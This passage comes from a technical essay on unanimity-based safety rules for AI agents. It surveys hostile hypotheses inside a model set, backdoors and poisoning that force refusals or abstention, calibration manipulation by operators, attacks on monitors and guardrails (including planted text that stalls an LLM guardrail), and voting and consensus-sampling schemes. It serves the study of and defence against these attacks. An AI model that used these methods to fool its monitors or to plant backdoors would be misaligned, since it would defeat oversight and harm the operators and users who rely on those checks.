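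Kosoy's rule avoids Christiano's case mainly by assuming it won't happen. In that case, all but one of the hypotheses were hostile, whereas Kosoy's limit would allow only about 100 in 100,000. She acknowledges that ε and δ are hard to determine. She also assumes that a predictor without hostile hypotheses is safe, and that asking the human never makes safe behaviour unsafe. A series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis, as another comment in the thread points out.

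Christiano accepted that the rule settled the issue for humans who always act the same way in the same situation. For humans whose choices are partly random, he expected the number of questions to be on the order of ε²/δ², which is 10,000 with the figures above. He was more worried that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Asking that many questions at one a second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

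The size of the ratio depends on whether a hostile hypothesis is simpler than the correct one. Under the priors in question, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight. If a hostile hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, padding it with arbitrary bits gives about 2¹⁰⁰ hostile versions that are no longer than the correct one. Neither Cohen nor Christiano had a proof of which is shorter. Cohen's best guess was that hostile hypotheses are longer, because they have to compute both what the human would do and when to mispredict it. Christiano replied that a short program that searches for a good model of a human could be shorter than the model it finds.

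### Whether hostile models would take turns

To exhaust the human, hostile models have to raise their false alarms at different times. Cohen doubted that they would, because the learner removes a model that errs, so only later models would benefit from the human being tired. Some moments are also more valuable than others, so many models would choose the same one, and a single answer from the human would remove them all.

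Christiano objected that a competent model would avoid a moment that many other hostile models would also choose, because the learner is almost certain to ask then. If the human can answer only a billion questions and there are 2 billion hostile models, then some of the 2 billion best opportunities must carry at most a one-half chance of a question. Cohen replied that the models commit to their predictions first and the learner asks whenever they differ, so it doesn't have to guess when to ask, and the answer exposes whichever model is wrong. A hostile model that revealed itself early would help the others only if the operators got tired of the questions and quietly raised α.

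Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", saw no reason why hostile models couldn't coordinate. Cohen answered that they never interact, that each has only one chance, and that a model would gain just as much by letting the others make the sacrifices. Another commenter suggested that a hostile model might prefer another one's success to the end of the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon, since two unrelated hostile models would probably value very different things.

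Cohen's argument is fairly convincing for hostile models that arise separately and try to take control, but it doesn't apply to a saboteur who plants them all and wants the learner to keep asking. That saboteur can schedule the alarms one at a time and accept losing a model after each, since every alarm adds delay. An operator who raised α in response would make things worse, because the true model might then drop out of the set while hostile ones remain.

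### When the questions arrive

Even a single question can do damage if the system asks it at the wrong time. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (2021) worried that hostile models could choose when the system asks for help. They might make it ask when the human is likely to answer badly, or make a self-driving car ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre.

Cohen answered that the learner imitates what the person would do when called on. If that person would crash after taking over at the last second, all the good models predict a crash, and the car crashes whether or not it asks. The system could also look a few steps ahead and give the person time to prepare, though some warnings would be unnecessary. Demski replied that the person would then have to stay as alert as a driver indefinitely, even with an excellent autopilot. A driver who is paying attention might avoid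 a crash that the same person would not avoid if interrupted while taking a drink. This directly challenges Kosoy's assumption that asking is always safe.

Christiano raised the possibility that all the well-behaved systems would block at once. Suppose a thousand learners each ask 1% of the time. If they ask independently, about ten questions arrive at any moment, and a small staff can handle them. If all the learners use the same model set, one hostile model in it can make all thousand ask at once. Any system that doesn't wait for permission would carry on in the meantime. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project to work out how to organise a world with many such systems, which would postpone the problem of simultaneous questions but not solve it.

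### Planting a dissenter by argument

An outsider who can't edit the model set may still be able to persuade the agent to add a model. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a sender who can't falsify data but chooses which variables to reveal and proposes a causal explanation of them. A naive receiver adopts any explanation that fits the data, so if two variables are correlated, the sender can always convince it that one causes the other. A sophisticated receiver adopts an explanation only when the data rule out the alternatives.

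Their main example is the MBA, a business degree whose holders tend to earn more. Suppose the degree does not raise earnings, and that ability and social skills lead people both to study for it and to earn more. A business school then draws attention to job experience, which does raise earnings. In the data, experience and the degree are unrelated overall, but they are related among people with equal earnings. If the receiver considers only these three variables, the only explanation that fits is that the degree and experience both raise earnings. So even a sophisticated receiver accepts a false explanation based on accurate data.

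To correct the mistake, an employer has to mention social skills as well as ability, because the degree and earnings are still correlated among people of equal ability. Burkovskaya and Starkov find that revealing one or two well-chosen variables is often enough to establish a causal link, but removing a link requires revealing every common cause. But the sender can't convince a sophisticated receiver that a causal link runs opposite to its true direction.

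Their receiver settles on one explanation, whereas a unanimity agent keeps several. This makes the planter's job easier, because a planted model can block an action without replacing the others. It only has to be plausible enough to enter the set. Fitting the data, which is all a naive receiver requires, may be enough for that.

Suppose the new supplier improves its terms, so that P and Q now both rate the switch at +3. Somebody then points out that the supplier's customers have more production halts than other factories. The only reason is that busy factories and short-staffed ones are more likely both to use the supplier and to have halts. The agent adds a model R, in which the supplier causes the halts, and R rates the switch at −2. If the operator shows that busy factories explain part of the pattern, the rest still supports R. R loses that support only once the operator has accounted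 for staffing too.

An agent's exposure to manipulation depends on where its models come from. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues has a fixed list of theories, so an outsider can only supply data that favours a theory already on the list. If an agent instead builds its list from the documents it reads, an outsider could use those documents to add a new theory.

The agent could test R by placing small orders with the new firm at random times, which would separate the firm's effect from those of busy periods and staff shortages. But R predicts that these orders will also do harm, so it vetoes the test. The new supplier could overcome the veto by paying for the trial. If R predicts that the trial orders will cost the factory 0.2 and the supplier offers 0.3 to run them, R rates the trial at +0.1 and no longer blocks it.

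## Measured attacks that make learned systems abstain

Researchers have attacked trained systems that abstain when uncertain, and have made some of them abstain on nearly every input. Almost none of these systems follows a strict unanimity rule. Most have one model that reports its confidence and abstains below a cut-off, and some have a separate monitor that can stop an action. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an attack on a full model set would work. But systems that require unanimity share the same basic weakness, because they also act only if a test passes. An attacker who makes the test fail gets the default without having to change the system's answer.

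### When abstaining counted as safe

In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) set out the view that a classifier can acceptably abstain when attacked with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it. A medical system that suspects an attack can ask for further tests, and a self-driving car can come to a controlled stop, both of which are much better than a wrong answer.

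They therefore define natural error as the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on, and adversarial error as the share that an attacker can turn into a wrong answer without the classifier abstaining. A classifier that always abstains has an adversarial error of zero, so only its natural error shows that it's useless. Neither error rises when an attacker forces a good classifier to abstain, so the scoring doesn't measure that attack.

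In the simplest version of their method, the classifier abstains on any input within a set distance of the boundary between two labels. Widening this band catches more adversarial examples but also makes it easier to force abstention, because an attacker doesn't have to move an ordinary input as far to reach it.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked confidence scores. Their method moves correctly classified images slightly towards the decision boundary and misclassified ones away from it, without moving any across. Every predicted label stays the same, so monitoring accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. But a system that abstains below a fixed confidence cut-off starts to discard right answers and keep wrong ones.

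The measure of damage was the error rate averaged over every possible confidence cut-off. For one standard image classifier, this average rose from 7.0% to 43.7%, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The attacker could see only the classifier's labels, and changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range. For a network trained with its own option to reject inputs, an attacker with full knowledge of the network raised the error rate on accepted images from 0.67% to 8.29%.

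They also attacked an ensemble of five networks, the closest thing in their experiments to a model set. Its average error rose from 6.4% to 18.2% when the attacker had prepared the attack on other kinds of network, and to 27.9% when the attacker had used networks of the same kind. In further tests, larger ensembles resisted better. But these ensembles average their members' confidence, which limits the effect of a large change in any one member. Under a unanimity rule, adding members would probably make it easier to force abstention, because each added member is another that might disagree.

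The attacker in these experiments has to know which predictions are right, but a saboteur who only wants abstention doesn't, because lowering confidence in every prediction is enough. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tests Bayesian neural networks, which hold a probability distribution over many possible networks, and finds that small changes to an image can shift the measured uncertainty a lot. Raising the uncertainty was easier than lowering it, which suggests that the saboteur also has the easier task. A saboteur has the same advantage under the unanimity rule, but the cause may be different, because Bayesian neural networks average over the possible networks instead of requiring them to agree.

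### Driving a certified classifier to its fallback

A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input would change a classifier's answer. If it fails, the system abstains and uses a fallback, such as a human reviewer. Certification is closer to the unanimity rule than a confidence score is, because the answer must be the same for every slightly altered version of the input, and one possible exception blocks it.

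In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed that an attacker can trigger the fallback at will using a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular mark. In their strongest result, the attacker trained a network to read handwritten digits. The certifier could guarantee 94.1% of the network's answers on ordinary images against the largest changes tested, but none when the images carried a small mark in one corner. The network still read 98.6% of the marked digits correctly.

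Attackers also succeeded when they could only add examples to the victim's training data. In one setting, adding 0.5% poisoned examples cut the share of guaranteed answers on marked images from 88.3% to 8.9%. The poisoning mostly failed to cause abstention in networks trained for certification against large changes, where the certifier still guaranteed up to 93.6% of answers on marked images. But a certifier checks only that an answer is stable, and networks trained this way read only 8.8% of the marked digits correctly on average, so most of those guarantees covered wrong answers.

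Lorenz and his co-authors also give a simple formula for the cost. If the system abstains on a share a of inputs, the average cost of a decision is

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model. If the model takes 1 unit of time per input and the person takes 1,000, raising a, the share of inputs passed to the person, from 5% to 95% raises the average time from 51 to 951. They advise designers to build a fallback that can handle every input, even though tests on ordinary data suggest that it will receive only the occasional difficult one.

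Three existing defences against backdoors did little to stop this attack. Two found nothing, because the attack doesn't push inputs towards any particular wrong label. The third removes inactive parts of the network. At best, it raised the share of guaranteed answers on marked images from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% on ordinary images.

### Uncertainty added by the operator

An operator has more control than any of these attackers because it owns the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly might attract a regulator, so the lender disguises the refusals as caution. It alters its model to label these applicants "uncertain", then sends them through a slow review or asks for more paperwork until they give up.

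Their theorem shows that this is always possible with a feed-forward neural network, the ordinary kind in which signals pass from input to output. For any region defined by upper and lower limits on some of the inputs, such as age between 18 and 35 and a credit score between 300 and 600, there is a second network that gives exactly the same outputs outside the region and adds any chosen non-negative amounts to the raw scores inside it. The proof builds this network by adding neurons that respond only to inputs inside the region and carry their signal through to the output.

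Raising the score of the losing answer lowers the model's confidence in the winning one. Suppose an applicant's raw scores are 4 for "will repay" and 0 for "won't repay". The standard conversion to probabilities gives "will repay" about 98%. If the altered network adds 3.5 to the "won't repay" score, the probability of "will repay" falls to about 62%. The model's best guess is still "will repay", but a lender that requires 70% confidence can now abstain.

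The construction in the proof needs more neurons as the control becomes finer, so the paper also presents a practical attack called Mirage. It retrains the model normally on everyone outside the targeted group. Inside the group, it trains the model towards nearly even probabilities that still favour the right answer. In the loan experiment, the target was 60% for the right answer and 40% for the wrong one. The lender's model stays as accurate as before, so an audit of accuracy doesn't detect the attack.

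The manipulation shows up in the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 60% of the predictions made with 60% confidence are right. If 94% of them are right, the model is underconfident by 34 percentage points. Expected calibration error groups predictions into ranges of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the ranges, weighting each range by its number of predictions.

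Rabanser and colleagues ran the attack on five datasets. The last column of the table gives the gap in the one confidence range the attack targeted.

| Data and targeted group | Group's share of data | Accuracy before and after | Average calibration error before and after | Gap in targeted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, one rectangular area | 5.31% | 97.62%, 97.58% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.372 |
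| CIFAR-100 photographs, willow trees | 1.00% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |
| UTKFace age estimation, white men | 22.92% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Loan repayment, under-35s with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans | 2.16% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Adult income data, married people in professional jobs | 8.39% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |

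Accuracy hardly changed on any dataset, while the average calibration error at least doubled. In the loan data, the model was correct about 94% of the time for the targeted group, at a confidence of around 60%, yet the overall gap between accuracy and confidence in that confidence range was only 0.114. Ordinary borderline applicants probably fell into the same range and made the gap smaller.

A regulator could easily measure all this with access to the lender's model, but a lender would normally refuse to hand it over. The proposed check therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The auditor supplies a reference set of cases with known answers. The lender commits to a model, so that it can't swap in another one later, and proves that each confidence score came from that model. It then proves that the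 calibration gap in every confidence range is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. The calibration test is necessary because a manipulated network would also pass a check that the lender ran its model correctly.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan record on a laptop, or about an hour for the 9,000 records in the reference set. The face data would take an estimated 333 seconds per image, or 18 days for 4,741 images.

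Choosing the limit is difficult. The paper suggests that an auditor might tolerate an average calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.03, both manipulated models of people's finances would pass and both unmanipulated image models would fail. Checking each range separately helps because an average can hide a large error in a small group, but an auditor still needs to know how much error is normal for unmanipulated models of the same kind.

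The lender can make the attack harder to detect by lowering confidence less, but then it can't pick out the group as cleanly. In the strongest version of the loan attack that kept accuracy intact, the gap was 0.114 and the confidence scores of the targeted group overlapped with everyone else's by 12%. In the weakest, the gap fell to 0.042 and the overlap rose to 49%. A lender that tried to lower confidence all the way to completely even probabilities would lose accuracy inside the group, which an ordinary audit would catch.

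A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often badly calibrated by accident. Passing doesn't prove much either if the reference set contains few people from the targeted group. As the researchers removed more of the group's records from the reference data, the attack became steadily harder to detect.

### Forcing a monitor to call for help

Outsiders can force abstention by attacking a system's sensors. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that schedule machine maintenance. A trained model reads recent sensor data and estimates how many more operating cycles an engine will last. The monitor compares each estimate with the last k estimates it accepted for the same engine. Remaining life can't go up, and it can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. If an accepted estimate was 80 ten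 cycles ago, the new one should be about 70. When a new estimate is too far from what the earlier ones imply, the agent abstains and a human planner decides.

With undisturbed data from 100 simulated engines, the monitor abstained on 2.7% of readings at k = 30 and 3.4% at k = 5, both under its 5% target. It abstained on 8% in runs where a language model made the maintenance decisions, because those runs used only readings from after the engines had begun to wear, when the estimates are noisier.

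Under a simpler monitor, a hidden attacker with one chance to alter the readings could have ordered needless maintenance on 52.9% of readings from healthy engines. This monitor, at k = 30, cuts that to 4.6%, as it was designed to do. But an attacker who designed the alteration to set off the monitor made the agent abstain on 96.1% of queries at k = 30 and 98.8% at k = 5. The paper offers no defence against this. If each case a planner handles costs $45, as the paper assumes, the attack costs the operator about $43 per decision. In normal running, planners and unnecessary maintenance together cost $6.90 per decision.

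Arunkumar and colleagues point out that such an attack alerts the operator and doesn't make the agent dispatch anything wrong, whereas an attacker who wants to corrupt a decision has to stay hidden. They suggest monitoring the abstention rate across the fleet and limiting how often any one machine can call for help, but tested neither.

This is reassuring only if the saboteur wants to freeze everything. Suppose a company makes 1,000 maintenance decisions a day, of which about 27 normally end in abstention. If a saboteur freezes another 20, all on one important production line, the total rises to 47, which is still under the 5% target, so an alarm on the fleet-wide rate could easily miss the attack.

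The monitor can also prolong a freeze by itself. A rejected estimate doesn't enter the history, so if an engine's condition has really changed, the monitor keeps comparing new estimates with outdated ones and may reject them too. Before the researchers corrected for this, the version with k = 5 abstained on 14% of clean readings.

### False alarms in safety filters

Language-model safety filters can also be made to block harmless requests, though most research on them concerns jailbreaks, which get harmful requests past a filter. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found innocuous-looking text, about 30 characters long, that made the filter Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of safe requests. To find such text, an attacker needs the filter's internal parameters, which are public for Llama Guard 3. The attacker must then get the text into the template that a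 user's software adds to each request.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 20 poisoned examples, after which it refused 78% of users' requests. They also describe a version with a backdoor that makes the model refuse only if a chosen phrase appears. Like the marked images, this backdoor would go undetected in any test that didn't include the phrase.

An attacker can also stop an agent without causing a refusal. Many agents now wait for a language-model guardrail to approve each action. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in web pages and files that imitates the structure of the guardrail's safety analysis, so that the guardrail keeps extending the analysis without reaching a verdict. Across eight models, this made guardrails write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. Six older methods, several of which try to distract a model with unrelated puzzles,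 increased output to at most 1.2 times the usual amount. In four complete agent systems, the longest delays were between 18 and 148 times normal.

The attack doesn't depend on low confidence or on disagreement between models, so counting abstentions wouldn't reveal it. Limiting the length of the analysis would end the delay, but the system would then have to allow or block the action without a verdict. Allowing it would let the attacker past the guardrail, and blocking it would let the attacker stop the agent from working. Better guardrails may not help either, because Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models follow the planted structure more faithfully and so could produce even longer analyses.

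### Telling induced uncertainty from real uncertainty

Uncertainty is real when it comes from the case itself, such as an ambiguous input or thin data, and induced when somebody has deliberately caused it. A single abstention usually looks the same either way. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that existing abstention methods can't distinguish between two innocent causes, a badly specified question and a model that doesn't know enough. They probably can't identify a malicious cause either.

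Checking calibration over many cases can expose induced uncertainty if the manipulation is in the model and affects its results on the reference data. A backdoor is also in the model, but it stays inactive until someone supplies the trigger, which an auditor's data won't contain. When an attacker alters a sensor reading, the model itself may be unaltered, so the input needs checking. A second sensor that the attacker can't reach might show that the engine hasn't changed. Dilation is even harder to detect, because the evidence can be genuine and the models unaltered.

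Some evidence suggests that uncertainty stays informative under attack. *The Value of Variance* (2026) examines debates between language-model agents, one of which has secretly been made to introduce plausible errors. The system's measured uncertainty was still much higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But that agent was trying to cause mistakes. A saboteur who wanted the system to abstain would raise its uncertainty on right answers, as Galil and El-Yaniv did, and so reduce the difference that makes the measure useful.

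Calibration also requires known outcomes, and a freeze can prevent anyone from observing them. A lender that turns a group away never learns whether those people would have repaid, so the auditor has to find records from lenders that accepted them. The factory agent has the same problem when one model's veto blocks the orders that would test that model.

An operator may also be able to pass the audit by making the model's uncertainty real. Suppose the lender stops collecting useful information about the group it wants to avoid. The model's predictions for that group would become less accurate, and if it is well calibrated, its confidence would fall to match, so it would pass the calibration test. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare accuracy between groups and then ask why the lender has so much less information about one of them.

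## Requiring less than full agreement

Any one model can freeze an agent that needs every model's approval, so a designer might let the agent act when most of them approve. A lower agreement threshold makes the agent harder to freeze but easier to lead into harmful actions. How good the trade is depends largely on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Four approvals out of five

Suppose an agent has five models. Each wrongly rejects a good act 5% of the time and catches a harmful one 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five approve a good act with probability 0.95⁵ = 77.4%, so under unanimity the agent doesn't take the other 22.6% of good acts. A harmful act passes only if all five models miss it, which happens with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

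With a threshold of four, the agent also acts when exactly one of the five models objects. This raises the chance that it carries out a good act by 20.4 percentage points (5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05), so it freezes on only 2.3% of good acts, a tenth as often as when all five must agree. The chance that it carries out a harmful act rises by 0.64 percentage points (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) to 0.67%, which is 21 times as high.

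The last two columns of the table assume that a saboteur has captured one of the five models.

| Approvals needed | Good acts frozen | Harmful acts passed | Good acts frozen if one model always rejects | Harmful acts passed if one model always approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.03% | 100% | 0.16% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.67% | 18.5% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 18.1% |

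A captured model that always rejects uses up the one objection that a four-of-five agent can ignore. The four honest models then have to agree unanimously, and on good acts they fail to do so 18.5% of the time. To freeze this agent at will, the saboteur has to capture two models, and to force any act through, four. With n models and a threshold of t, freezing takes n − t + 1 captured models and forcing takes t. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a designer can make one attack harder only by making the other easier, or by adding models. (Kosoy's margin makes a similar trade with prior weights instead of votes.)

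A single veto can be cheap to buy. In the parliament of Poland–Lithuania, the liberum veto allowed any deputy to end a session and cancel everything it had passed. In the 18th century, Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to use it, blocking reforms that would have strengthened their neighbour. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, and the veto broke up 32 of those. Deputies sometimes met as a "confederation", where the veto didn't apply, and one such session abolished it in 1791.

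The right threshold also depends on what each mistake costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, score a threshold by

loss = share of good acts frozen + κ × share of harmful acts passed.

Here κ is the odds that a proposed act is harmful, multiplied by how many times worse it is to allow a harmful act than to block a good one. For the five independent models, requiring unanimity has a lower loss than requiring four to agree only if κ is above about 32. If one proposed act in 100 is harmful, unanimity is therefore better only when allowing a harmful act is over 3,000 times as bad as blocking a good one. That might be the case for deleting a company's only backup, but not for sending a badly worded email.

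A lower threshold also removes the guarantee that the agent won't end up worse off under every model, because it allows voting cycles, as majority rule does. Suppose there are five options, and model 1 ranks them a, b, c, d, e from best to worst. Each later model takes the previous model's ranking and moves its first option to the end, so model 2 ranks them b, c, d, e, a. The agent starts at a, and an operator offers it e, then d, c, b and a again. Four of the five models rank each new option above the one it replaces, so the agent accepts every swap. If neighbouring options in a ranking differ by 1 and each swap carries a fee of 0.1, the agent ends up back at a, but 0.5 worse off under all five models. An agent that requires four of five models to agree is safe from such cycles only when there are fewer than five options.

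### Votes to shut down a plant

Engineers face much the same choice with the automatic shutdown systems of process plants. A sensor can miss a real danger or cause a spurious trip, a shutdown when nothing is wrong. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), by the safety consultancy Kenexis, starts with a single sensor that has a 3.3% chance of failing when the plant needs it. Adding a second sensor and letting either one stop the plant cuts this to 0.14% but doubles the rate of spurious trips. Requiring both sensors to signal danger before a shutdown makes spurious trips over 1,500 times rarer than with one sensor, but raises the chance of missing a danger to 6.6%.

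Many plants therefore use three sensors and shut down when at least two of them detect danger. According to Kenexis' figures, this arrangement misses a danger 0.43% of the time and causes about 1/500 as many spurious trips as a single sensor.

These are votes to stop, so a unanimity agent with three models is like a plant that any one of three sensors can shut down. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, such a plant can tolerate two sensors that miss a danger but not one false alarm. A plant that shuts down only when two of the three sensors vote for it can tolerate one of each. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that a broken sensor in this second plant changes how many of the others must vote. If it is stuck on "shut down", either of the other two can stop the plant alone, and if it is stuck the other way, both must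 vote to stop it. The captured model changed the four-of-five agent's voting in the same way.

Lundteigen and Rausand also warn that a spurious trip can cause harm. Restarting a plant can be more dangerous than running it, repeated false alarms make people stop trusting the system, and an airbag that inflates for no reason on the road can cause a crash.

Kenexis' figures appear to assume that sensors fail independently. Lundteigen and Rausand add a term for failures with a common cause. Voting hardly helps against these, because they affect every sensor at once. If they make up a tenth of the failures that cause spurious trips, a two-out-of-three system trips at least a tenth as often as a single sensor, instead of 1/500 as often.

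### When models share their mistakes

The same problem affects the five-model agent, and it hurts unanimity most. Suppose all five models share a blind spot that covers 5% of harmful acts and err independently on the rest, with each still missing 20% overall. Requiring unanimity then lets through 5.0% of harmful acts instead of 0.03%, while requiring four of five lets through 5.3%. Suppose also that all five wrongly reject the same 1.1% of good acts, and that each still rejects 5% in total. The agent then freezes on 19.1% of good acts under unanimity and 2.5% under four of five.

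So unanimity still causes most of its freezes but has lost nearly all of its extra protection. With these numbers it's never the best choice, because four of five has a lower loss for any κ below 67, and the agent would do better never to act once κ is above about 19. When the errors were independent, unanimity was the best choice for any κ between about 32 and 2,400.

In this example, unanimous approval is weaker evidence that an act is good than four approvals out of five. Exactly four approvals are 67 times as likely for a good act as for a harmful one, but five are only 16 times as likely, because all five models approve any harmful act that falls in the blind spot. Li and Hai prove that this can happen in their voting model, where a common factor shifts every vote, if errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

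The blind spots in the example give any two models' errors a correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. That is a realistic figure. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same average among ten language-model judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, that had to pick the better of two responses. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ carry as much independent information as

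n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges, which here is about 3.5.

Better models didn't have more independent errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies made little difference. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of task and found that asking the same model again was nearly useless, because its repeated votes were almost perfectly correlated.

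Unanimous mistakes are common enough to matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and all nine were wrong on 51. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 38 items in one dataset, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent. Some of these items may be hard or ambiguous, since the "right" answer in both studies was whatever most human annotators chose. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure.

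Adding models doesn't necessarily fix this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, proves that making a majority-voting committee larger can't by itself guarantee an error rate below the correlation multiplied by one member's error rate. If the correlation is 0.21 and each member is wrong 20% of the time, that limit is 4.2%.

It helps more to add models that fail in different ways. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority can outvote them, but under a unanimity rule the agent would freeze whenever one of them wrongly rejected a good act. So a designer who wants a varied set of models probably also has to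 lower the threshold for agreement.

The risk added by a lower threshold also depends on how many models share a blind spot. If only three of the five share one, the other two can still catch a harmful act. A unanimity rule then allows the act only if both of them miss it, which happens 4% of the time, while a four-of-five rule allows it if at least one of them misses it, which happens 36% of the time. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that errors shared by a whole panel and errors concentrated in a small group call for different ways of counting votes. They suggest using a small set of examples with known answers to find out which kind of error a panel has.

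Li and Hai tested how much a well-chosen threshold reduces loss. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of their test items, chose thresholds, and measured the loss on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold based on the loss from each kind of error, as if errors were independent, reduced the average to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77, so most of the improvement came from considering the loss from each kind of error. However, none of their models was hostile, and a saboteur can create correlations that did not appear in earlier tests.

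### Consensus sampling

Voting works for an agent that has to approve or reject a proposal. A system that writes text or code has too many possible responses to vote on, and two good models will rarely write exactly the same thing. The consensus sampling method of Kalai and colleagues instead uses the probability each model assigns to a response. For k models, it works as follows.

1. Pick one model at random and draw a response from it.
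2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to that response.
3. Return the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. Otherwise, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

The designer sets s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the number of attempts. Suppose there are three models, one of them hostile, and s is 2. The two honest models give a harmless response probabilities of 10% and 8%, and the hostile model gives it 0. The two lowest figures average 4% and all three average 6%, so the method returns the response two-thirds of the time. Now suppose the hostile model proposes code with a hidden flaw. It gives the code a probability of 90%, and each honest model gives it 0.01%. The two lowest figures average 0.01% and all three average about 30%, so the method returns the code roughly once in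 3,000 tries.

A smaller s is stricter. At s = 1, only the lowest figure counts, so one model can veto a response by giving it zero probability. Kalai and colleagues mention in a footnote that the safety guarantee still holds at s = 1, but an adversary can force abstention. A hostile model can do this by putting all its probability on responses that the others would never give. At s = 2, a single zero halves the average but doesn't reduce it to zero. In general, s hostile models can force abstention, and the safety guarantee fails once more than k − s are hostile. With five models and s = 2, two hostile models can force abstention and the guarantee fails at four, the same as for a four-of-five vote.

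The guarantee is that for any set of unsafe responses, whether or not anyone can recognise them,

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

In each round, the chance of drawing a particular response is the average of all k figures. Multiplying that average by the ratio in step 3 gives the average of the s lowest figures, which is at most the average for the s safest models. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times as high.

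If the safe models would each produce a hidden flaw once in a billion responses and R is 10, the system does so at most once in 100 million. In a talk about the method, Kalai said that it isn't very useful where even good models fail often. If the safe models each gave in to 5% of attempts to bypass their restrictions, the bound would be 50%. The bound applies to each response separately, so the risk can build up over many responses.

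The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round returns a response. Z depends on the models' overlap. For two models, this is the smaller of their two probabilities for each response, added up over all responses, so it is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same response. In the three-model example, a hostile model can lower Z to half the overlap of the two honest models, but no further. If the honest models overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the system abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, which is 59% for R = 5 and 35% for R = 10. Getting this limit below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the risk of the safe models.

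Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the same models can abstain less often without a worse risk guarantee. But the models' outputs may overlap very little in practice. Even small differences in punctuation habits add up over a long text, so two safe language models might almost never agree, and the system would stop acting even without a saboteur. The researchers suggest having a small, trusted model write the response while larger ones supply hints or check the result.

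### A version that always answers

Designers of distributed systems, in which many computers work on one task, distinguish between safety, which means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness, which means that something good eventually does. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Consensus sampling can likewise meet its safety guarantee by abstaining every time.

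In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) also wanted liveness. Their Reliable Consensus Sampling runs the same R rounds but records every rejected response and its ratio. If every round fails, a "trace phase" shortlists the responses with the highest ratios, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it. It then returns the response with the largest total, so it never abstains.

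With three models and s = 2, that total is the highest probability from any single model. A hostile model can give its own response nearly 100% probability, so that response wins if it reaches the shortlist. The ratios should usually keep it off the shortlist when the honest models overlap a lot, but the trace phase is most likely to happen when they don't.

The risk guarantee gains a second term:

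risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

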